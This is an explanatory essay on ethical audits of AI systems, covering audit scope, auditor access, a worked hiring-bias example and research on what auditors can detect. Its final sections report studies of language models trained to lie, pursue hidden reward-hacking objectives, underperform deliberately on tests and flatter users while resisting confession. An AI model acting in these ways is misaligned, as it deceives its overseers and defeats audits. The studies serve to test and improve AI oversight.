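# Ethical audits of AI systems and their dependence on the cooperation of the audited organisation

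## What an ethical audit is and what it needs from the organisation

An ethical audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, and of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated ethical principles such as fairness, safety and privacy. Researchers have devised audits for software that screens job applicants, ranks search results, classifies images or helps doctors reach a diagnosis, and more recently for the large language models behind chatbots. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to a 2014 article, although the idea comes from older fields such as financial accounting, where auditors check whether a company's books are correct and complete. AI auditors do a similar job and face a similar difficulty, because the system, the records and the people who understand them are mostly inside the organisation being audited,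 known as the auditee.

*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a piece of software, a working process or a whole company. The definition leaves the choice of principles open, so somebody has to state what fairness means, for example, before the auditor can compare conduct with it. Mökander and Floridi are mainly interested in what an organisation ought to do beyond its legal duties. They also want the audit to be independent of the auditee's day-to-day management, but this is a weaker requirement than most readers would suppose, because a separate department inside the company can meet it. One of the sixteen constraints on auditing they list is that auditors may lack the access or information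 they need.

Other kinds of checks have similar names. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and in a law the term may refer to anything from a company's self-assessment to a rigorous outside review with access to the data.

A benchmark test is much narrower than an audit. It is a fixed set of questions that produces a score. TruthfulQA, for instance, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas and scores a language model's truthfulness as a percentage. Mökander and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field. An auditor can use the score as evidence, but must also ask whether the model is truthful enough for the company's intended use and whether the company has described its truthfulness honestly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026),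 a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, distinguishes evaluation from verification. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or its operator, while verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. In an audit, which can include both, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on the result.

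An impact assessment asks what a system might do to people and to society, either before anyone uses it or once it is running. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) treats it as a separate method from auditing. Practitioners are less tidy. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people who do this work in seven countries and found them using "audit" and "risk assessment" interchangeably. In financial auditing a risk assessment is one step in planning the audit, and Schiff and colleagues keep to that usage. (Their interviews date from 2022 and all the interviewees worked in the private sector, so the study is a picture of an early, commercial part of the field.)

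A regulator's inspection is harder to distinguish from an ethical audit, and the Ada Lovelace Institute classifies it as a form of auditing. The two may use much the same methods, but an inspector checks for compliance and can use legal powers if a company refuses access. An ethical auditor usually has to rely on the company's goodwill, and may apply a standard stricter than the law. Legislation is narrowing this gap in some places. New York City, for example, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools.

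### Who carries out the audit

Some auditors are employees of the auditee, some are outsiders whom it has let in, and some are outsiders who never asked.

Internal auditors check their own employer's systems. One of them, in Spain, told Schiff and colleagues that the company assesses products before launch, using 14 questions tied to its five ethical principles. Internal auditors can reach systems and colleagues that an outsider would struggle to reach, but they have less credibility. Mökander and colleagues warn of collusion, and of managers who ignore recommendations that threaten the business. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that the public does not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. *Outsider Oversight* objects that the company commissions, conducts, pays for and controls the audit.

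Some external auditors work on terms that the auditee has agreed to. They may be accounting firms, specialist start-ups or public bodies. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested new models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the testers found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These tests covered only models, so they were less than full audits of the companies, but they too depended on agreement, because the testers could not have seen an unreleased model unless its developer had let them.

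External auditors who work without permission use whatever they can obtain from outside. The best-known case is ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported systematic racial bias against defendants of colour.

Mökander and colleagues call uninvited audits adversarial and invited audits collaborative. Adversarial auditors mainly want to expose harm, while collaborative auditors want to give assurance and improve the system. They favour collaboration because assessing a language model takes resources and expertise that its developer is best placed to provide. They also concede that there are reasonable doubts about a collaborative auditor's independence. Both points seem right, and they conflict, because the help that makes an audit well informed also gives the audited organisation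 influence over it.

### Governance, model and application

How much help auditors need depends on what they are auditing. Mökander and colleagues divide auditing into three layers. Suppose one company trains a language model and another builds a CV-screening tool on top of it.

A governance audit examines the company that trained the model. The auditors look at who is responsible for what, how staff chose and documented the training data, and whether the company has a working procedure for catching risks. A model audit examines the language model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular task. The auditors test, among other things, how well it performs, how it handles unexpected inputs, and how easily someone could extract private information from its training data. An application audit examines the CV-screening tool. The auditors check whether its purpose is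 lawful and ethical, whether it stays within the uses for which the model is suitable, and how it affects applicants over time.

Unfair discrimination is largely an issue for the application layer, because what counts as unjust varies with the setting and jurisdiction. The Ada Lovelace Institute also points out that a system may show no discriminatory results in laboratory tests and still produce them when an employer uses it in a particular way.

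The layers require very different levels of access. Governance auditors need the most, including documents, premises, staff and information about how the company trained the model. Model auditors need the training data and almost the same access to the model as its developer has. Application auditors can learn a lot by feeding in inputs, recording outputs and reading what the company has published. An uninvited auditor is therefore mostly confined to the application. That auditor might establish that the CV tool rejects too many women, but be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the training data, in how the second company adapted the model, or in a warning that somebody ignored.

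Mökander and colleagues expect the full report of a governance audit to go to the company's managers and directors, and note that such reports usually stay private. They want the results of application audits made public, at least in summary. The public therefore learns least about governance audits, where auditors depend most on the company's cooperation.

On their account, the layers give real assurance only in combination. The auditors of the CV tool, for example, need the model audit's list of known weaknesses to check whether the tool's designers allowed for them. Few of the 23 organisations that Schiff and colleagues studied worked that way. Ten did only governance audits, five audited only algorithms, four did both, and the other four sold auditing software.

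### What the auditee can give or withhold

The audited organisation controls permission, scope, access to the system, data, documents, staff time, money and consent to publish. Restricting any one of these can severely weaken the audit, even if the organisation is generous with the rest.

Auditors first need the organisation's permission. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, which is no use for a system that a company runs only in-house. Once the auditors have access, they and the organisation agree on the scope, meaning the systems, questions and dates that the audit will cover. The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed negotiated the scope with the client and often renegotiated it during the work, while hoping for further contracts from the same client.

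These auditors could test a model thoroughly only if the client was able and willing to share the model and its data. To check a hiring tool for bias against women, for instance, an auditor needs to know which applicants were women. According to Verma and colleagues, developers often regard record-keeping as slow and optional, so even a willing company may have no documents to hand over. Staff also have to find time to explain what the records leave out. The interviewees said an audit could take from a few weeks to a year or more, depending partly on how available the client was.

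Payment and publication have more to do with what auditors feel able to say. When a private firm does the audit, the audited organisation commonly chooses and pays the firm. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. Nearly all the reports that Schiff and colleagues heard about were for readers inside the client company, and the auditor did not decide whether anyone outside saw them. Developers of frontier models usually grant access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders therefore have little means of telling whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding.

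Auditors can have different degrees of access to a system. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and see only its outputs, much as a customer can. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the inside of the model: its weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also includes fine-tuning in white-box access, which means training the model a little further to see what emerges. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, the company might reveal the probabilities that the model gave to different possible outputs. Another arrangement lets auditors run any procedure they like on the model but not copy it, which partly addresses companies' concerns about theft.

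An auditor with access to all of a model's weights still does not know what the company's own tests found. Casper and colleagues therefore add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for documents, source code, training data, deployment details and internal findings. Writers draw the boundaries differently, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, but typically not the training data.

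That paper argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence of how the actual system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues agree that querying the system is useful but think it far too little for a rigorous audit. They compare an auditor limited to queries to someone judging a piece of software without reading or changing its code. Experiments are needed to determine how much an auditor misses at each level of access. An outside assessor may even work inside the company as an embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's.

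### Coverage and candour

The auditee's choices affect an audit's coverage and candour. Coverage is the share of the relevant systems, uses, periods and risks that the auditors examine. Candour is how fully and frankly the auditee informs the auditor, and the auditor informs the readers of the report.

Suppose an employer has used four hiring tools for two years, and any of them might treat people unfairly by sex, race, age or disability. That makes 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations of tool, year and risk. If the employer agrees to an audit of one tool, for the past year, for sex and race, the auditors will examine two of the 32 combinations, or about 6 per cent. This figure is crude, since one tool may handle most of the applicants, but someone who read only that the auditors had "audited the company's hiring software" would not know how limited the audit was. If a different tool marks down people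 with gaps in their careers, and so rejects many mothers, the audit will miss the problem because it doesn't cover that tool, even if everyone involved is honest and the auditors publish their full report.

In another version of the case, all 32 combinations are in scope, but the employer's staff already know about the career gaps. They say nothing, and they remove the applications with gaps as "incomplete records" before handing over the data. The auditors analyse the data correctly and find no bias. Coverage appears complete, but the audit has failed on candour. It could also fail on candour if the auditors discovered the problem, told the employer, and then published a summary saying that the tools had performed well overall.

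A careful reader can spot thin coverage if the audit report states its scope, but a lack of candour from the organisation is much harder to detect, sometimes even for the auditors. Brundage and colleagues account for this in a scale of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest can they rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, the researchers placed the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

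## How an audit turns an ethical principle into a finding

An auditor cannot test a principle such as fairness directly, so they have to turn it into a claim that evidence could disprove, and then obtain that evidence. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an order of work for auditors inside companies: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing, reflection and follow-up. Schiff and colleagues later found that outside auditors follow roughly the same order, though what they do at each stage, and how thoroughly, varies greatly.

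An invented company uses one AI tool to screen applicants for warehouse and engineering jobs. The tool scores each application, and applicants above a pass mark go on to a recruiter. Over one year, 1,000 men and 600 women apply. The company has published a promise to use AI fairly and hired an auditor to check whether it does.

### From principle to testable claim

The auditor needs to know which of many ethical principles to test. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024), a review of the academic literature, describes four that an expert group appointed by the European Commission put forward: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which roughly means that people can understand what a system does and why. Even fairness, in the group's guidelines, covers both freedom from bias and discrimination and people's ability to contest a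 decision and seek redress. The company could do well on one and badly on the other, so each needs its own test. The auditor would compare how men and women fare to test for bias, and might test for redress by tracing some rejected applicants who complained and checking whether anyone reconsidered their cases.

The company often also supplies the principles that an ethical audit uses as its criteria. If this company had promised only to explain its decisions, the auditor might report that it explains rejections clearly and never ask whether they were fair. The auditor could propose an outside standard, but the company would have to agree to it.

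Suppose the principle is freedom from bias between the sexes. "The tool is fair to women" is too vague to test. A testable version is "In each type of job, over the past year, the tool passed women at close to the same rate as men." The auditor can include "in each type of job" only if the company discloses that the tool screens for more than one, and companies do not always know such things about their own systems. Schiff and colleagues heard from auditors whose clients had no basic inventory of their models.

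### The measure and the threshold

The auditor has to define "close to" with a number. The usual measure in hiring is the impact ratio. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who pass, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women pass, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

That is the most common threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. It comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, under which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. This is only a rule of thumb, so the agencies may act on a smaller difference if it is both statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one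 that rests on a handful of applicants. An employer whose test falls below four-fifths can still defend the test by showing that it is valid, for example that its scores predict job performance. In 2023 the EEOC issued *Title VII and AI*, a document on how these requirements may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

The official standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (liability for unequal outcomes whatever the employer intended) are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The following month, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the commission planned to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and effective in January 2027. Separately, the commission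 planned to propose ending employers' duty under the guidelines to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Disparate impact remains in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. According to Ogletree Deakins, a US employment law firm, a large disparity that an employer cannot explain may also be evidence of intentional discrimination.

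Losing the records would be worse for auditors than losing the rule, because they can take a threshold from another source but cannot replace data that nobody collected. Some employers may also stop testing for this kind of discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to continue.

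An ethical auditor can suggest a stricter threshold, such as 0.90, but the client may make the final decision. The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed let whoever had requested the audit choose the threshold when improving a model's fairness might reduce its performance, or the reverse. A ratio of 0.85 would then pass or fail depending on the threshold the company chose. The two sides should at least agree on the threshold before anyone sees the results, since a company that already knows its ratio is 0.85 has a reason to prefer 0.80.

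### The data and the test

For each applicant, the company has to supply the type of job, the person's sex and the tool's decision. With all three, the auditor of the invented company gets these results:

| | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 360 of 600 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Engineering jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 0.60 |
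| Both together | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 276 of 600 (46%) | 0.96 |

The tool treats men and women alike in the warehouse applications. In engineering, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60, far below four-fifths. A gap this wide would rarely arise by chance among 600 applicants. If women had passed at the men's rate, 60 of them would have reached a recruiter instead of 36.

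Suppose the company provides the same file without the column for the type of job. Every number in the file is correct, but the auditor can calculate only the bottom row, where the ratio of 0.96 appears to pass comfortably. The problem disappears mainly because 240 of the 276 women who passed had applied for warehouse jobs. A smaller reason is that two-thirds of the women applied for these jobs, which had a higher pass rate, compared with 60 per cent of the men. If women had divided their applications as men did, their overall pass rate would have been 43.2 per cent and the ratio 0.90, still well above the threshold.

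Leaving engineering out of the scope gives the company an even better result, a perfect 1.00. This might happen for innocent reasons, since the warehouse may have far more vacancies, or its manager may be the one who answered the auditor's emails.

The EEOC's guidelines avoid this problem by judging impact separately for each job. Some places allow other kinds of pooling. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, New York City's rules on audits of hiring tools let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, although an employer relying on such an audit must contribute data from its own use. Pooling employers can hide one employer's poor ratio among the good ratios of the others, just as pooling jobs does in the example.

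Missing records can harm an audit as much as missing columns. In the example, the tool rejected 164 women who applied for engineering jobs. If the company never recorded the sex of 80 of them, and the auditor drops those applications as incomplete, the women's pass rate becomes 36 of 120, or 30 per cent, and the ratio rises from 0.60 to 1.00. An auditor should therefore ask how many records are missing, and whether rejected applicants are more likely to be among them. If an employer has kept no data and employs unusually few women in a job, the US enforcement agencies may infer adverse impact from the lack of records. An ethical auditor has no such power and can only report that the test was impossible.

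The choice of measure can also reverse the verdict, even when the data are sound. The impact ratio compares all applicants, qualified or not, but someone defending the tool might prefer to compare only the qualified ones. Suppose that 300 of the 400 men and 90 of the 200 women who applied for engineering jobs were qualified, and that everyone who passed was among them. The tool then passed 120 of 300 qualified men and 36 of 90 qualified women, or 40 per cent of each group, so the ratio is 1.00. Whether this clears the tool depends on how somebody decided who was qualified. If the company made that judgement using the same kind of CV data that the tool uses, the second measure may repeat the tool's bias. The auditor would want to see the criteria and test them on a sample of applications, and the company would have to provide both.

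### How people use the tool

So far the auditor knows what the tool did, but the applicants' outcomes may differ because recruiters can often overrule a score. The tool's log shows a ratio of 0.60 whatever the recruiters decide. If they advance 40 of the men whom the tool rejected for engineering jobs but only 4 of the women, 160 of 400 men and 40 of 200 women go forward, and the ratio falls to 0.50. If they advance 24 of the rejected women and no rejected men, it rises to 1.00.

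To find this out, the auditor needs a record of the recruiters' decisions and needs to ask the recruiters whether they read the rejected applications or just work down the list. Without that help, the auditor can report only on the software. Under the EEOC's guidelines, agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job and usually leave its parts alone if the overall result shows no adverse impact. An ethical auditor might reasonably be stricter, because recruiters who correct a biased tool this year may leave the company next year while the tool remains.

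The data leave out people who never apply. Suppose the company rewrites its engineering advertisement in a way that puts many women off, and the following year only 100 women apply, of whom 30 pass. If the men's pass rate is still 30 per cent, the impact ratio has risen from 0.60 to 1.00, although fewer women pass than before. The EEOC's guidelines partly allow for this, since a difference too small to breach the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. An auditor would have to look at the advertisements and talk to people outside the company to notice that women had been discouraged.

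A good impact ratio also doesn't show that a tool is useful. A lottery would give men and women about the same chance of passing, but it would be a poor way to choose engineers. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question to ask of any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. In New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter similarly objected that an audit made up only of impact ratios equates bias with any difference between groups. The objection is fair, since a tool with a ratio of 0.60 might be measuring a skill that engineers need. A tool might also reject many good engineers and still have a ratio of 1.00, if it rejects men and women equally often.

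The auditor needs a validity study to settle the matter. If the study tests whether scores predict performance, the auditor must know how well people did in the job after the tool scored them. Only the company has that information, and only for the people it hired. Under the EEOC's guidelines, the employer is also expected to look for an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact.

### The finding, the remedy and the follow-up

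A useful finding states the claim, the evidence, the threshold and anything the auditor did not test. In the example, it might read: "Over the past year, the tool passed 18 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men who applied for engineering jobs. The impact ratio of 0.60 is below the agreed threshold of 0.80. The auditor did not test whether scores predict performance in the job." A finding that women passed at 96 per cent of the rate for men across all 1,600 applications would be just as accurate, but it would give most readers the opposite impression.

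To recommend a remedy, the auditor has to know the cause. Suppose the company shows the auditor how the tool calculates its scores, and the auditor finds that engineering applicants get extra points for five years of unbroken employment. This counts against anyone who has taken time off to look after children. The auditor can recommend removing those points. If the company had kept the scoring secret, the auditor could have recommended only that it investigate the problem or stop using the tool for engineering jobs. An auditor in the United States told Schiff and colleagues about a real case in which the team dropped 20 of a model's inputs and adjusted some of its settings, after which the model had far less disparate impact.

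The auditor then has to check whether the remedy worked. When run on the same 600 engineering applications, the corrected tool might pass 112 men (28 per cent) and 50 women (25 per cent), a ratio of 0.89. This result is encouraging, but it comes from last year's applicants, so the auditor should repeat the test on new applications some months later and look again at what the recruiters are doing.

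The company could meet the threshold more easily by keeping the points for unbroken employment and lowering the pass mark until 50 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women pass. The ratio would be 0.82, just above four-fifths, but the tool would still penalise people for career breaks. An auditor who came back only to recalculate the ratio would miss this.

Many auditors never get to do a follow-up audit. One told Schiff and colleagues that she could not re-examine several systems because her clients had stopped using them. When she could repeat an audit, the field had changed so much that the previous year's metrics were no longer enough.

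### What auditors do in practice

Schiff and colleagues interviewed about a third of the 100 auditors they approached, typically for about 45 minutes. Eighteen of the auditors' organisations audited other companies, and the auditors at the other five checked their own employer's systems. Clients usually wanted an audit because they expected regulation, particularly the European Union's AI Act, and to a lesser extent because they feared for their reputation. Some were also convinced that their AI ought to be ethical, or had realised that ethical problems in a model were often a sign of poor quality.

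The auditors spent most of their effort on identifying risks and validating models, less on measuring those risks, and the least on reducing them. Their most common model test compared outcomes between groups, as in the hiring example. In most cases, they examined only a model's outputs, not the wider process in which people used it.

The auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, at the expense of principles that are harder to measure. Schiff and colleagues attribute this to regulators' emphasis on technical risks, and clients tended to ask for whatever the regulations covered. Even a competent audit may therefore provide little information about, for instance, whether applicants keep any real control over decisions that affect them. Some of the auditors were uneasy about this. One, who worked inside a Canadian company, had planned to define fairness, measure it and declare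 each system fair or unfair, but gave up the idea after reading more about the subject.

The auditors interviewed talked mainly to data scientists, engineers, compliance staff and executives. They sought out members of the public in only a few cases, so a usual audit would be unlikely to include the women who decided not to apply for the engineering jobs. Even inside the company, the right people could be hard to find. One auditor said that nobody could locate the data or the colleagues who had decided on a system's trade-offs. Another complained of firms that appoint someone to check for algorithmic bias but give that person no budget or tools. The auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to keep basic records, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing. Several said they might not be doing "true" audits.

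External reporting was weaker still. Almost every audit ended in a technical report, usually for the client alone. One auditor said a company might edit an internal report into something more suitable for its website, as a "sweetener for regulators". Many auditors had no specific way to judge an audit's success, and some had never thought about the question. Others counted an audit as a success if the client acted on the recommendations. This seems the right test, but outsiders cannot apply it if they never see the recommendations.

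These are auditors' accounts of their own work, and the researchers let them redact or amend what they had said, so the picture is, if anything, probably a little flattering. For *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) observed an audit more directly, following the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit by an external auditor. Mökander concludes that ethics-based auditing has significant conceptual, technical and institutional limitations but can help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks if they design it properly. AstraZeneca gave access to its internal activities and, as the thesis discloses, paid for the doctoral research, so researchers who study audits evidently need the auditee's cooperation almost as much as auditors do.

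Schiff and colleagues concede that most external AI audits did not yet meet the usual criteria of independence, adequate knowledge of the client's internal controls, and open reporting. They see this as a stage in a young profession's growth and think it is too early to call it a failure. Later work only partly supports that view. New York City has settled the choice of measure for hiring tools. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) requires auditors to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and employers to publish information about the audit. Elsewhere there has been less progress. Nearly three years after Schiff and colleagues began their interviews, Nandi (2025), in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*, was still arguing for standard procedures and agreement on the skills an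 audit team needs.

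## What auditors can detect with different levels of access

### How many cases an auditor needs

An auditor who compares two groups usually works from a sample, and a small sample can create or hide a gap by luck. The standard error measures this. It is roughly how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases sampled, the standard error of the difference between the rates is

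√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Suppose the rates in both groups are near 50 per cent. With 50 cases per group, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. With 5,000 per group, 100 times as many, it falls to 1 point. Auditors usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, so a 15-point gap in the smaller sample would be weak evidence of a real difference, while a 3-point gap in the larger one would be hard to dismiss.

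The formula assumes that the auditor draws cases at random. If the company picks the records, even 5,000 of them may give a precise but biased estimate. An auditor who can query the system directly avoids this problem by writing test cases, but the company still decides how many queries to allow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how fast customers can query a public product may stop evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

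Queries can also be expensive, particularly if a person has to judge each answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which the company runs the many evaluations needed to support a statistical claim and the auditor checks far fewer.

### Trading access for data

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran simulated audits to measure how much each of three resources helps an auditor. Access is how much of the model the auditor can see, and data is the number of queries the auditor can make. Compute, or computing power, is the size of the auditor's own tool, a small neural network called a probe. They trained probes 64 times at every combination of the three, with different random choices each time, and then drew contour lines joining the combinations that scored equally well. If a line joins high access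 and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries.

At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final output. The next level adds the numbers used to produce the output, such as the probabilities a language model gave to the words in its reply. Further levels add the activations of the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output and working back.

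The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, adjusting the training to produce a wide range of gaps. They scored the probes by mean absolute error, the average size of a probe's mistakes. If the true gap is 0.10 and the probe estimates 0.13, the error is 0.03.

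The probes made between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on how many queries it made. For all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs and mainly needs enough of them.

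In the second task, the developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The probe had to distinguish these altered responses from honest ones across 1,500 small classifiers. Its performance was measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen altered response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than random guessing, and 1.00 is perfect.

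Probes given only the predictions reached about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. A yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. On average, access to the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly when the probe had access to the model's internals. An auditor who suspects this kind of tampering therefore can't make up for a lack of access with more data.

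The third task used four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These were the average AUROC scores:

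| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored slightly higher than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, so most of the benefit came from a fairly modest increase in access. These figures are averages, and scores varied widely between models. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra data could make up for missing hidden layers. A rule that set the level of access from tests on one model might therefore be wrong for another.

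The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds, and some scores were about chance. More data often made the results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the original lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

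This is probably the most important result for real audits, because an auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to look for. The researchers could train their probes because they knew which replies were lies. An auditor would have to obtain such examples, and a probe that scored well on them might do worse on other replies. An AUROC of 0.98 also does not mean that a probe is right 98 per cent of the time. If only one reply in 10,000 is a lie, even a very good probe may raise far more false alarms than true ones.

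The simulations have other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs each, and the language-model results come from benchmark data and a single audit question. Better probes might get more from the same resources. The simulations also define access as access to activations, which leaves out weights, training data, documents and interviews. The experiments are good evidence that the value of access depends on the audit question, but the exact trade-offs probably won't transfer to a commercial system.

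### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading models had been limited to black-box testing and a little background information. Their argument is mainly about rare failures, which averages can miss. If a system fails badly on one input in 100,000, an auditor who sends 10,000 random queries has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. No finite set of queries can prove that a failure does not exist, and the auditor has to guess which inputs are worth trying.

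An auditor with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the output, then using those calculations to find inputs that cause failures. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, which sometimes exposes problems that are hard to trigger through inputs alone. Developers train models to withhold harmful abilities, but a little fine-tuning can bring those abilities back, so an auditor who can fine-tune a model may find out whether they are still there.

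Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, an auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If no classifier can use the activations to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that is much stronger evidence that the model does not treat them differently.

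Black-box access also prevents the auditor from testing the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor who cannot switch off the filter in front of the model may not know whether the refusal came from the filter or the model. Access to data and documents also helps auditors find problems. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked, and an outside auditor can use a company's own test results to see what remains to be tested.

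*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box testing on the grounds that auditors can easily query a system repeatedly and can use the same tests on very different models, since the tests do not depend on how a system works inside. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. According to Casper and colleagues, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The fairness result from Goyal and colleagues gives Google's position some support, but only for questions that auditors can answer from a system's outputs.

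Auditing games are a more realistic test than a probe. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. In a later game, black-box access was also not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

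Four teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, and some may have been more skilled than others. The result also does not show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference, because it combines the two, and a company might be willing to share only one.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with less clear-cut results. They trained 56 versions of a language model, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two methods of training in the behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each examination, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

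With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best sets of tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished passages of text for the audited model to continue. White-box tools did worse than these, helping somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit but on average doing slightly worse than ordinary chat on the models with the stronger training against confession. One white-box tool, which adjusted activations to make a model more honest, misled the investigator because models often admitted to faults they did not have.

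This does not refute Casper and colleagues. The investigator was an AI model that often failed to make good use of the evidence its tools produced, and a skilled person might have done better. It also lacked the training data, which at least one successful team in the auditing game could use. The hidden behaviours were trained in deliberately, which Sheshadri and colleagues warn may make them easier to find than problems that emerge by accident. But their results suggest that access to a model's internals is of little use until auditors have good tools for interpreting them.

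The successful black-box tools also needed more control than a chat window provides, such as the ability to submit raw text that isn't divided into user and assistant turns. Even an auditor who never looks inside the model may have to ask the company for such features.

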